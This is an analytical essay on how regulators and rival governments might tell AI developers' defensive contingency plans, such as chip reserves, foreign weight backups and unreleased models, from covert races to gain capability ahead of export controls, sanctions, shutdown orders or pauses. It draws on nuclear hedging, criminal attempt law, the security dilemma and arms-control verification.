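# Telling defensive contingency planning from covert capability preparation by AI developers

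## The restrictions that AI developers plan for

Frontier AI developers are companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China. All of them depend on chips and customers that a government can take away, and sometimes a government can also take away their right to run their own models. The US government has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since 2022, China keeps lists of barred American firms, and in 2026 members of Congress proposed powers to switch models off. Companies can prepare for such events by buying chips early, keeping backup copies of their models and training models that they do not release. A company that wanted to reach a new capability quietly, before a government or a rival could object, would take much the same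 steps.

Suppose two companies each buy two years' supply of chips from the same supplier in the same month. One expects an export ban and wants to keep serving its customers afterwards. The other wants to finish a secret training run before anyone can object. Their invoices, delivery dates and electricity contracts match. How could an outsider tell the companies apart, and with how much confidence?

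### What a developer depends on

Most export policy targets dependence on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Compute comes mostly from specialised chips, and analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis by Barath Harithas for the Washington think tank CSIS, put the number of processors used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cited estimates that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. He left out smuggled chips and machines that Chinese firms rent abroad, so the Chinese figure is better read as a minimum.

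Chips need data centres, with power and cooling, and these take years to plan and build. A developer without enough data centre capacity of its own rents it from a cloud company. Training produces the model weights, a very large file of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model, so a developer with a backup in a second country still has a working model if it loses the first data centre. A customer who uses the model over the internet has no copy and loses the use of it when access ends. Developers also need engineers, many of them foreign nationals, and paying customers to cover their costs.

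Network access can be lost fastest. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from its newest models, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), and the company switched the models off for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. A ban on chips stops new deliveries, but installed chips keep working, and the damage builds up over months as rivals install newer ones. This delay makes a stock of chips worth buying.

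The effects also vary within a country. In The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), the founder of a Chinese research firm predicted that the tighter US chip rules of November 2026 would put acute short-term pressure on model training and data-centre construction. The founder of an education company that only builds applications on top of models reported almost no effect so far.

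Of the restrictions that developers plan for, limits on new data centres take effect most slowly. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in the American midterm elections. About 33 restrictive ones passed, mostly because of concerns about electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure. A developer can see such a vote coming and build elsewhere.

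### Export controls

An export control forbids anyone to send a listed item, or technical knowledge about it, to certain countries or buyers without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the lists and grants the licences. How much a licence requirement restricts exports depends on how officials treat the applications. Until January 2026, officials presumed they would refuse licences for certain advanced chips bound for China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The conditions, printed in the Federal Register, limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume that its maker ships for use in the United States, and require the buyer to block unauthorised remote users.

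Export controls can also apply to specific organisations. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that it regards as a threat to national security, and suppliers need a licence to send them controlled goods. A listed company that designs chips but does not make them can lose access to its manufacturer. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes one round in which BIS listed two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, after which contract manufacturers needed a licence to deliver the chips they had made for those companies.

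American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Export restrictions can therefore prevent a developer from sharing its technology with some of its own employees. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute.

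BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. HSF Kramer describes these "is informed" letters as an informal tool that the agency increasingly uses; Nvidia received some in 2025 about sales to China. Outsiders may not learn of such a letter for some time, so they could misjudge a hurried purchase or a sudden move of servers that was a reaction to one.

The notice that exporters get of new export controls can vary from months to days. The Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule, which, among much else, controlled the export of model weights, in January 2025. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, but the next administration never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security filed the replacement rule, *Addressing Remote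 Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to the dates in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule formally removed the control on weights and set one on rented compute. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 of them.

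Some of those affected got more notice. A data centre that already served Chinese customers above the limit had 90 days to obtain a licence, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes a 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way. Others got none, because BIS now holds that a 2023 control already covered part of this business. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats that position, with some sarcasm, as a retroactive ban. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a narrower claim, that the older control covers cases in which a Chinese company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or used more than half of a data centre's compute remotely. BIS had earlier advised, in guidance that WilmerHale quotes, that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, so a company that relied on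 that advice could now look like a violator without having changed what it did.

An attentive company also had more than three days' warning. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls the November rule "long-awaited", and BIS had openly backed a bill in Congress on the same subject, so a Chinese developer that stocked up in October did not need a secret tip.

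China's Ministry of Commerce runs the same type of controls. In April 2025 it barred exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 American entities. It has suspended the measure for a further two months from 10 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The United States has also suspended, until 10 January 2027, a rule that would extend the Entity List to firms at least half owned by listed parties. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the American suspension to China's suspension of its curbs on rare earths, and warns that BIS can bring the rule back without further notice. Companies in both countries therefore plan for restrictions that are already written and could return within weeks.

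### Sanctions

Export controls restrict the transfer of goods and knowledge, while sanctions target a person or company and can block nearly all business with it, including payments. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control designates the targets, freezes their property under American jurisdiction and forbids Americans to deal with them. It normally gives no advance notice, since a target could use the time to move its money. The same ban covers any company at least half owned by designated parties. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) compares the suspended export rule to this ownership rule.

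The nearest Chinese counterpart is the unreliable entity list. Beijing put 11 American entities on it in April 2025, barring them from trade with China and new investment there. This measure is also under a two-month suspension, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) adds that Chinese companies may apply for permission to deal with the listed firms. Sanctions threaten to cut an AI developer off from customers, banks and suppliers at the same time, and stockpiled chips are little help against that.

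### Shutdown orders

A shutdown order requires a developer to stop running a model, or not to release it. In late November 2026 the main American proposals for a general power to issue such orders were still pending in Congress, though the June order against Anthropic had achieved a similar result through export law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the best-known bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to stop their systems and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, and developers that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year from sales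 to others. It would therefore not cover a model that a company uses only internally, however capable, such as the one the secret training run in the invented example would produce.

Anthropic has lobbied for a slower procedure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* summarises its draft, under which the Commerce Department could block a release only with a federal judge's approval, and only over risks on the scale of $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or injured. The court case would give a developer some notice, whereas an emergency order from Homeland Security might leave it only hours.

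*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes the industry's private preparations for a disaster caused by AI. Congress would probably respond to such a disaster by trying to slow or stop development, and part of the planning concerns how to "educate" Congress afterwards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises and said that it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. It is unclear from the reports whether any of the companies also plans to keep a model running despite an order to stop.

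### Negotiated pauses and caps

A pause temporarily stops a specified activity, usually the training of larger models. A cap limits compute or capability and may have no end date. A company can adopt either on its own, competitors can agree to one, a legislature can impose one, and governments can write one into a treaty.

The restrictions in effect so far are voluntary. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January, while continuing smaller research runs. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders responded by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Both statements appear in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further,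 halting the training of any system that takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in total to train until a federal review process exists. As Landes reports, the bill is in committee.

Fewer restrictions exist between governments. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On wider safeguards, Trump said that both men wanted at least a minimum but had not discussed definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. Negotiating a real cap would take months, with much of the talks in public view, so it would give developers more warning than any other restriction and more time to act before it took effect.

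### Who is watching whom

The question about the two chip buyers arises in three relations, and the watcher can see different things in each.

A developer's own government has the most power to inspect it, because it can demand records, question staff and attach conditions to licences and contracts. The government worries that a company's backup plan would let the company carry on after a lawful order to stop.

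A government that wants to restrict AI abroad usually has to work through suppliers. BIS cannot inspect a laboratory in Hangzhou, so the November rule requires chip exporters to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. Beijing is in the same position with American developers, and Washington with European customers. Some companies respond with public promises. Microsoft, for example, told Brussels that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe, a pledge that RUSI cite. This plan is public and does not involve building any new capability.

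In the remaining relation, two governments watch each other's developers, and each may suspect that the other's companies act for the state. Harithas, writing for CSIS as an imagined Chinese planner, suggests that Beijing could hide large computing clusters behind the electricity demand of aluminium smelters, and that Washington might not learn of a major advance until a year or two later. He reasons from incentives and does not identify any such site. An American official who finds the reasoning persuasive will still be suspicious of a large Chinese chip purchase, and a Chinese official has the same reason to be suspicious of a model that an American company has trained but not released.

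## Contingency plans, hedges and advance preparation defined

A *contingency plan* is a set of steps that a company or state will take only if a stated event, the plan's *trigger*, occurs. For example, a developer might plan to move its customers to another firm's data centres if an export ban stops its chip deliveries. A *hedge* is a capability or stock, such as spare chips in a warehouse, that someone acquires now to keep an option open without having decided to use it. *Advance preparation* means taking steps now to act before a feared restriction arrives, or to make the restriction ineffective when it does.

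Contingency plans, hedges and advance preparation are all responses to an expected restriction, so a developer that holds back a model because it still makes too many mistakes isn't doing any of them.

Any reserve softens a restriction a little, but it becomes advance preparation when its owner means it to defeat the restriction's purpose. If a government bans chip sales to slow a rival's progress towards stronger models, a stock that keeps existing customers online does little against that purpose, while a stock that trains the next model defeats it. A stock can also change category without any physical change. Chips in a warehouse stop being a hedge on the day the board decides to finish a training run on them before the ban. The definitions therefore apply to particular steps at a particular time, and a single company can have a contingency plan, a hedge and advance preparation under way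 at once.

### Five questions

| Question | Contingency plan | Hedge | Advance preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does action depend on a trigger? | Yes | Buying does not; use is undecided | No; the expected restriction only sets a deadline |
| When does the actor act? | After the trigger | Acquires now, uses later or never | Now, ahead of the restriction |
| Can the actor undo it? | Before the trigger there is nothing to undo | Usually, by selling the stock or letting a contract lapse | Often not, once a model exists |
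| Does the scale fit the feared loss? | Yes | Roughly | It fits the goal, which may be much larger |
| Is it hidden from those entitled to know? | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

A contingency plan needs a trigger that outsiders can check, such as the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revoking a supplier's licence. If the trigger is that "conditions have become hostile", nobody can check whether it has been met, so the company can act whenever it likes and the plan isn't really a contingency plan.

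Acting early does not by itself show that a company is doing more than contingency planning. The November rule on rented compute took effect three days after BIS filed it, so a plan that left every step until then would have been useless. Any serious plan therefore includes some early work. To qualify as a hedge, that work must be something the company can still back out of, and its scale must be reasonable.

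How far a company can reverse its preparations depends on what it has acquired. It can resell chips. If it deletes a model, its engineers still know how to train another, and an outsider cannot easily confirm that no copy survives. Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, because developers lose control of the model at that point (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

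Judging the scale of a reserve requires an estimate of the loss it would cover. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin cites a person familiar with the operations of the Chinese developer Moonshot, who said that losing all its overseas computing power could lengthen the gap between major releases from roughly six months to more than a year. A reserve large enough to restore the six-month gap would fit that loss. A reserve five times larger would need another explanation, possibly fast growth in demand.

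The fifth question depends on who has a right to know. *Covert* here means hidden from people with a legal or agreed right to the information, such as a regulator with reporting powers or an inspector under a treaty. Foreign governments usually have no such right without an agreement. Competitors and journalists don't have it either, so a company that hides its chip orders from rivals is keeping an ordinary business secret.

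### Covert and advance are independent

Because any of the three can be open or hidden, secrecy and haste give four combinations. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Open to those entitled to know | Hidden from those entitled to know |
|---|---|---|
| **Not advance preparation** | A published reserve: a developer reports six months' worth of spare chips in its annual accounts | A confidential continuity plan that the developer also withholds from a regulator with a right to see it |
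| **Advance preparation** | An announced race: a developer says that it will finish a training run before a new rule takes effect | A hidden training run: a developer trains a model that it has a duty to report, and does not report it |

Most confidential continuity plans belong in the top left cell, next to the published reserve, because nobody outside the company has a right to read them. A plan becomes covert only when the company keeps it from someone who has a right to see it. Even then, the company may have an ordinary reason for withholding it, such as fear of a leak, and the plan may still be only insurance.

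Under the November rule, some data centres that already serve Chinese customers must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to Lin. A Chinese developer could race openly against that deadline by announcing that it will complete its next model on those machines by 16 February. It would hide nothing and might break no rule, yet it would end up with the model that the rule's supporters hoped to delay. Officials therefore should not treat openness as evidence that there is no race, or secrecy as proof of one, because a developer that is only planning for continuity may also keep its plans secret.

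Research on nuclear weapons suggests why the two properties do not always occur together. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguishes four ways in which states pursue the bomb: hedging, sprinting, hiding and "sheltered pursuit" under a major power's protection. Sprinters and hiders both want the weapon as soon as they can get it. Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, describes Narang's later book as arguing that the United States and Russia could sprint because nobody was in a position to stop them, whereas weaker states have to hide. On this theory, concealment depends largely on how vulnerable an actor is. A small developer under a hostile regulator might therefore hide a modest hedge, while a large one with friends in government could race in public.

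### Preparation and attempt in criminal law

Courts have long had to decide when preparing for a crime becomes a crime. The law of attempt punishes people who set out to commit an offence and do not complete it, but it does not punish "mere preparation". Judges in the common law tradition looked at how much the person still had to do. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a private body that drafts model laws, adopted a different approach, which the treatise chapter *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* describes as a shift of focus to what the person has already done. The drafters wanted to widen liability because they thought someone who takes purposeful steps towards a crime is dangerous enough to stop even when the crime is still some way off.

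Under section 5.01 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, the prosecution of an unfinished crime has to show that the person had the state of mind the offence requires and took a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime. A step qualifies only if it is "strongly corroborative of the actor's criminal purpose". The Code's examples include lying in wait for a victim, scouting the location, and possessing materials specially designed for the crime or that "can serve no lawful purpose of the actor under the circumstances".

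Much of this applies to AI. The Code treats purpose and conduct separately and requires the conduct to be evidence of the purpose, so a boast or a suspicious motive is not enough. The words "under the circumstances" also help in judging goods with many uses. For example, the lawful purpose of a warehouse of advanced chips is obvious when the owner is a cloud company with thousands of customers, but less obvious when it is a trading firm with no customers, engineers or data centre.

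The Code also gives a defence to a person who abandons the crime, but only if the change of heart is voluntary and complete. It is not voluntary if the person stopped because detection had become more likely, and it is not complete if the person only decided to wait for a better moment. By this standard, a developer that suspends a secret training run because inspectors have announced a visit would not count as having abandoned it.

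The test fails for AI mainly because an attempt has to aim at something the law already forbids, and the American bills that would forbid training very large models are still pending. A company that hurries to finish before such a bill passes is attempting something lawful, even if it alarms other people. Attempt law also works best for one person with one purpose. In a company, the chief executive may sign a purchase order as insurance while the head of research signs the same order to win.

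Judges still disagree about where preparation ends and an attempt begins, even though courts can summon witnesses and seize documents, which a foreign government cannot do. In *People v. Lehnert* (2007), the trial judge refused to acquit the defendant of attempted murder, but an appeals court reversed the conviction. The prosecution then asked the Colorado Supreme Court to decide whether the defendant had taken a "substantial step" toward the crime.

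### Nuclear latency and hedging

Scholars of nuclear weapons have studied actors that prepare before deciding whether to act, which criminal law largely ignores. They begin with *latency*, which Pilat describes in *Exploring Nuclear Latency* as having many or all of the technologies, facilities, materials and skills for nuclear weapons without having fully operational weapons. Latency requires no intention to build a bomb, since a country that enriches uranium for its power stations moves closer to one whether or not it wants it.

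*Never Say Never Again* (Levite, 2002) used the term *nuclear hedging* for a deliberate version of this. A hedging state keeps, or at least appears to keep, the option to build weapons within several weeks to a few years. Levite placed the strategy between pursuing the bomb and giving it up. *Iran's Nuclear Programme* (Bowen and Moran, 2014) shortens the idea to "nuclear latency with intent".

Narang's book, *Seeking the Bomb*, divides nuclear hedgers into three types, and Shaw quotes his descriptions of them. A technical hedger develops the relevant technology, and its position on building weapons is "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never". An insurance hedger would build weapons "if X happens", where X is typically the loss of a great power's protection. A hard hedger faces a serious threat without such protection and lacks only domestic agreement to build weapons. MIT's *A look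 at how countries go nuclear* lists Argentina and Brazil as technical hedgers, Japan and Germany as insurance hedgers, and Sweden and Switzerland as hard hedgers.

An AI developer that builds up general training capacity is like a technical hedger. One that stores chips in case of an export ban is like an insurance hedger, and one whose engineers are ready while its board is split is like a hard hedger. Of the three, only the developer preparing for an export ban has anything close to a contingency plan.

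This literature's strongest lesson is that an actor can remain undecided for decades. According to Bowen and Moran, the Japanese government secretly examined the option of nuclear weapons after China became a nuclear power in the mid-1960s, and its defence agency did so again in 1995. Both studies concluded that Japan should continue to rely on the United States. Japan has meanwhile complied with the international inspection arrangements that took effect there in 1977. Some scholars doubt that it ever adopted hedging as a national strategy. Llewelyn Hughes, whom Bowen and Moran cite, argues that Japanese policy-makers only made sure that the formal barriers to a weapon could be overcome. A company could similarly drift into a hedge through flexible contracts and generous orders that nobody thought of as a strategy.

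George Quester, an early writer on the subject, saw how a state could exploit being undecided about building nuclear weapons. It could stockpile plutonium first and design bombs later, and until the design work began, its leaders could honestly deny any work on bombs. An AI developer that had stockpiled chips but not started a training run could just as honestly deny that it was developing a new capability.

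A hedge can also do harm while it is unused. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, calls latency a slippery concept but accepts that countries appear to gain at least some power to deter others by being close to having a weapon. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* likewise argues that an unarmed nuclear programme can bring political leverage, although states face many obstacles in using one to gain security. A rival government could therefore object to an unreleased AI model even if it believed the owner had no plan to use it.

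The comparison is weakest on how long it takes to turn the option into a capability. A state with enriched uranium still has to enrich it further and build a working device. The time it takes to go from a permitted position to a prohibited capability, known as breakout time, is long enough for other states to notice and respond. A trained model has almost no breakout time, because its owner can already run it. Chips are more like uranium, because a training run still takes months.

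Measurement is difficult in both fields. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whom Shaw quotes, thought any general measure of nuclear latency was "likely to be a chimera". Chips are easier to count than expertise, but the same number of chips can train more capable models as training methods improve.

Shaw also criticises Narang for studying only states that had explored the possibility of nuclear weapons, so the theory doesn't cover the majority that never did. The same fault would be serious for AI. An analyst who sorted every developer into a type of hedger would mislabel a company that bought chips only to keep up with its workload, because the scheme has no category for developers that aren't hedging. Levite (2019) recommends considering alternative explanations and warns that the work depends on good primary data. International inspectors collect a good deal of that data on nuclear programmes,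 but there is no comparable inspectorate for AI developers.

### Three hard examples

*A copy of the weights abroad.* OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models in the United States and serve other countries over the internet, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The closest real parallel to a foreign copy involves ordinary software. In April 2025 Microsoft announced that it would store back-up copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland. European partners would get the legal right to use the code if a court ever required Microsoft to suspend its services. The company would litigate first, and its president, Brad Smith, said the back-up arrangements would follow "if we ever find ourselves losing", Fortune reports.

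The partners' use of the code is a contingency plan with a clear, public trigger. The Swiss copy is also advance preparation, because Microsoft wants it there to keep a suspension order from cutting off its European customers. Microsoft announced all this itself, so it belongs with the openly announced race in the table and shows that advance preparation need not be sinister.

The number of copies of model weights hardly matters, because one copy works as well as ten. An observer would learn more from the computing power kept with the copy. Weights stored beside several thousand idle chips could be in use the same day, unlike weights in an offline archive. The event that would trigger the copy's use also matters, because using a copy after the developer's own government has ordered the model shut off would defeat a lawful order, while restoring one after a fire would not.

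A transfer can also become unlawful quickly. Reddie recounts that the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic imposed a licence requirement on two models, and that a later letter lifted it for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Sending a copy abroad without a licence while the requirement applied would have been a violation, even if the company only wanted a back-up.

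In April 2026 Anthropic judged its most powerful model at the time too dangerous to release to the public. It gave access to the US government and to a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. On the first four questions, this looks like advance preparation. The capability already existed, and Anthropic could use it without waiting for a trigger. The company could not have erased the know-how, and the model's size did not correspond to any particular loss. But Anthropic's stated reason was unrelated to any coming restriction, and its own government had access. If that reason was sincere, the model was neither a hedge nor advance preparation, and relying on the first four questions alone would have produced a false alarm.

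A company can also use an unreleased model through internal deployment, which means running it inside the company, for example to write code or help design the next model. A finished model in storage can be a hedge. Once the company's researchers work with it every day, the company has already decided to use it, and the remaining question is whether it has hidden the model from someone entitled to know about it.

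That question may currently have no clear answer in the United States. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) examined the Trump administration's framework for frontier models in October, when it was still unpublished. Among other things, it was unclear which models the framework covered. A developer cannot fairly be accused of concealment before it can find out what it has to report.

A developer can pay the owner of a foreign data centre for an option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to rent capacity later at an agreed price. This is close to a pure hedge because the developer has not yet decided whether to rent, the right expires on its own, and the contract records how much capacity it covers and when.

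The November rule complicates matters for Chinese developers. It restricts "remote access" but does not define the term, as WilmerHale points out. An unexercised option provides no computing power, so it seems to fall outside the rule, but exercising it could trigger the licence requirement.

The dates in the contract may be better evidence of its purpose than its legal status is. A right to rent at any time in the next three years looks like insurance against losing capacity elsewhere. If the developer can exercise the option only in a period that ends just before a known licence deadline, the contract looks like part of a race to beat that deadline.

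### The argument that only intent separates the cases

In each of these examples the classification depended partly on what the company meant to do. A sceptic can turn this into a general argument that outsiders will never be able to tell insurance from a covert race:

1. Insurance and covert preparation require the same steps, such as buying chips, copying weights and training models.
2. Where the steps are the same, the cases can differ only in what the actor intends.
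3. Outsiders cannot observe intentions, and an actor with something to hide will lie about them.
4. Outsiders therefore cannot tell the cases apart.

The third premise has good support. Bowen and Moran concede that intent largely defines hedging and that states that hedge are very unlikely to admit it. They also quote James Acton, another nuclear scholar, on "how difficult proving intent really is".

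The first premise is much weaker, because it is true of single steps but not of most longer sequences. The two chip buyers had matching paperwork, but they would use the chips differently in the months after delivery. A company protecting its customers against a ban can leave the extra chips switched off and sell them if no ban comes. A company finishing a secret training run has to keep thousands of chips working together for months whether or not a ban comes. An outsider can therefore learn something about a trigger by watching what a company does while the trigger has not occurred.

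Outsiders can also observe scale and reversibility. To judge scale, they can estimate the size of a stock and compare it with the size of a loss. Reversibility depends on contracts and on what the company has physically built or trained. Judges who apply the Model Penal Code reason similarly when they infer a purpose from a substantial step, as do Bowen and Moran when they compare Iran's uranium enrichment with the needs of its civilian reactors.

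A careful deceiver could prepare for these tests, though some are harder to pass than others. A written trigger is weak evidence by itself because it is easy to add to a plan. Scale and reversibility deserve more weight because faking them means giving up the capability that the deceiver wants. A company that buys only what its customers would need during a ban has nothing left for a secret training run unless it cuts those customers off, and it cannot train a model on chips that it keeps boxed and ready for resale.

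The sceptic's argument does not apply to a company that has made no decision, because an observer with access to every email would still find no hidden intention. The observer can only ask what the company could do and how easily it could turn back.

The reply is weakest for a fast-growing company. If demand for its models doubles in a year, a stock of chips that looks twice as large as needed in January is the right size by December. A secret training run could use the surplus in the meantime, and comparing the stock with expected demand would not expose it.

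## Why the same activity supports both readings

Guessing why the fast-growing company has spare chips is a new version of a problem governments have long faced. They have had to guess what other countries' railways, navies and missiles were for, often with little evidence except the equipment itself. Political scientists have studied when such guesses are most dangerous, and much of what they found applies to AI.

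### The security dilemma

Many of the steps that make one country safer make others less safe, as Jervis (1978) pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. This is the *security dilemma*. People within a country can avoid it by putting bars on their windows or moving to a quieter street, which threatens nobody else. Britain, however, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any navy that could do this could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever the British intended.

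The dilemma can arise even when no one is aggressive. A government that believes its neighbour is peaceful still has to allow for the neighbour changing its mind or its leader, because no government can bind its successors.

Suppose a Chinese cloud company doubles its stock of chips because it fears a tighter American ban and wants to keep its customers online. Officials in Washington see that the company could now train a much larger model, so they tighten the ban, and the company buys whatever chips it still can. Each side has responded sensibly to a real danger and made it worse. A developer and its own government can avoid this spiral more easily because courts can enforce rules on the developer and restrain the government, while no such authority exists above two states.

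According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and on whether outsiders can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. Combining these two conditions gives four cases. "Status-quo states" are those content with the existing order.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Status-quo states buy the same arms as aggressors, and striking first is the best protection. | The dilemma is milder. New arms add more to their owner's security than they take from anyone else's. |
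| **Postures differ visibly** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Status-quo states can choose recognisably defensive arms, and an aggressor's purchases give warning. | Doubly stable. Nobody peaceful needs offensive arms, and whoever buys them gives notice. |

Jervis thought that most periods of history resembled the top right cell and that Europe before the First World War resembled the top left. Yet he placed the technology of the early 1900s in the bottom right. Leaders believed that attack had a large advantage, so they raced to arm and then to mobilise.

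In AI, the nearest equivalent to an attacker's advantage is a lasting advantage for the first country to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If that country could permanently hold back its rivals, waiting would be reckless. If rivals could catch up within a year, each country could wait to see what the others did. Nobody has settled which is true, but the years before 1914 suggest that governments will act on whichever they believe.

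When equipment for defence and attack looks alike, observers often judge intent by quantity. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and reasonably asked what it wanted more arms for. But Jervis warns that such inferences easily go wrong, because states underestimate how threatening they look to others. A heavily armed state may only be frightened, in which case it will disarm if others conciliate it and arm further if they confront it. The same caution applies to comparing a developer's chip reserve with the loss it is supposed to cover, because an outsider's estimate of that loss may leave out dangers that the developer takes seriously.

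### Why assurances carry little weight

Asking the developer what the chips are for would not help an official much, for a reason that the political scientist James Fearon gave in 1995 when writing about war. He argued that states sometimes fight when a bargain would have left both sides better off, partly because each side has private information about its own strength and resolve and has reasons to misstate it. A state that is bluffing will say the same thing as a state that means it, so the statement alone doesn't show which is which.

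Developers have private information too, and their reasons for misstating it depend on the audience. A company may play down its computing power to a regulator and exaggerate it to investors.

A signal is believable when it would cost a liar much more than it costs an honest party. Suppose a secret training run is worth $500 million to one company, while a second company only wants insurance. Each would gain $100 million if a regulator believed it only wanted insurance, perhaps because the regulator would then renew its licence. A press release costs almost nothing, so both companies issue one. Buying chips is expensive, but both companies want them, so the purchase doesn't distinguish the two either. The regulator then asks each company to let an outside auditor seal its spare chips for a year. The company that wants insurance had planned to leave them idle, so it loses perhaps $10 million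 in rent it might have earned. The other company would lose its $500 million training run, so only the company that wants insurance would gain by agreeing.

The seal helps distinguish the two in this example because it would hinder covert preparation more than defensive planning. But a company with a second, undeclared stock of chips would readily agree to it, and an honest company might refuse because it expects to need the chips for new customers in the spring.

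A company can also stake its reputation on a public promise, as Microsoft did when it told Brussels that it would fight any order to suspend its European services. Such a promise carries some weight between a company and its customers, but Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, regard public statements between governments as weak commitments. They doubt that any realistic promise can outweigh a state's interest in its own survival. They put more hope in verification, which doesn't change either side's incentives but lets each side see when the other breaks its promise.

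### Distinguishability and integration

Verification has worked for some technologies and failed for others. Dual use is the usual explanation for failure, but it cannot fully explain the difference because every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) replaces the single label with two properties.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by whether the military version looks different, whether developers build it differently, whether users deploy it differently, and how long it takes to convert the civilian version to military use. A battleship is easy to distinguish from a merchant vessel because it has heavy guns and armour and shipyards build it differently. Where distinguishability is low, inspectors need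 to see much more to detect a violation.

*Integration* is how widely a technology is used in the armed forces and the civilian economy. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspection can reveal beyond what it was meant to check. A visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but a visit to a drone factory could reveal weak points in other military drones and the trade secrets behind commercial ones.

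To test the idea, Vaynman and Volpe compiled a data set of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms. Several technologies changed character over time, so the researchers divided the 24 into 29 episodes, which fall into four patterns.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | 2 episodes: early satellites, and long-range rockets since 1970. States reached agreements with few information problems. | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. States could often agree if they accepted intrusive inspections or limited only a few activities. |
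| **High integration** | 16 episodes, including aircraft, warships and artillery. States reached agreements but relied on their own intelligence or restricted what inspectors could see. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. States reached almost no agreements. |

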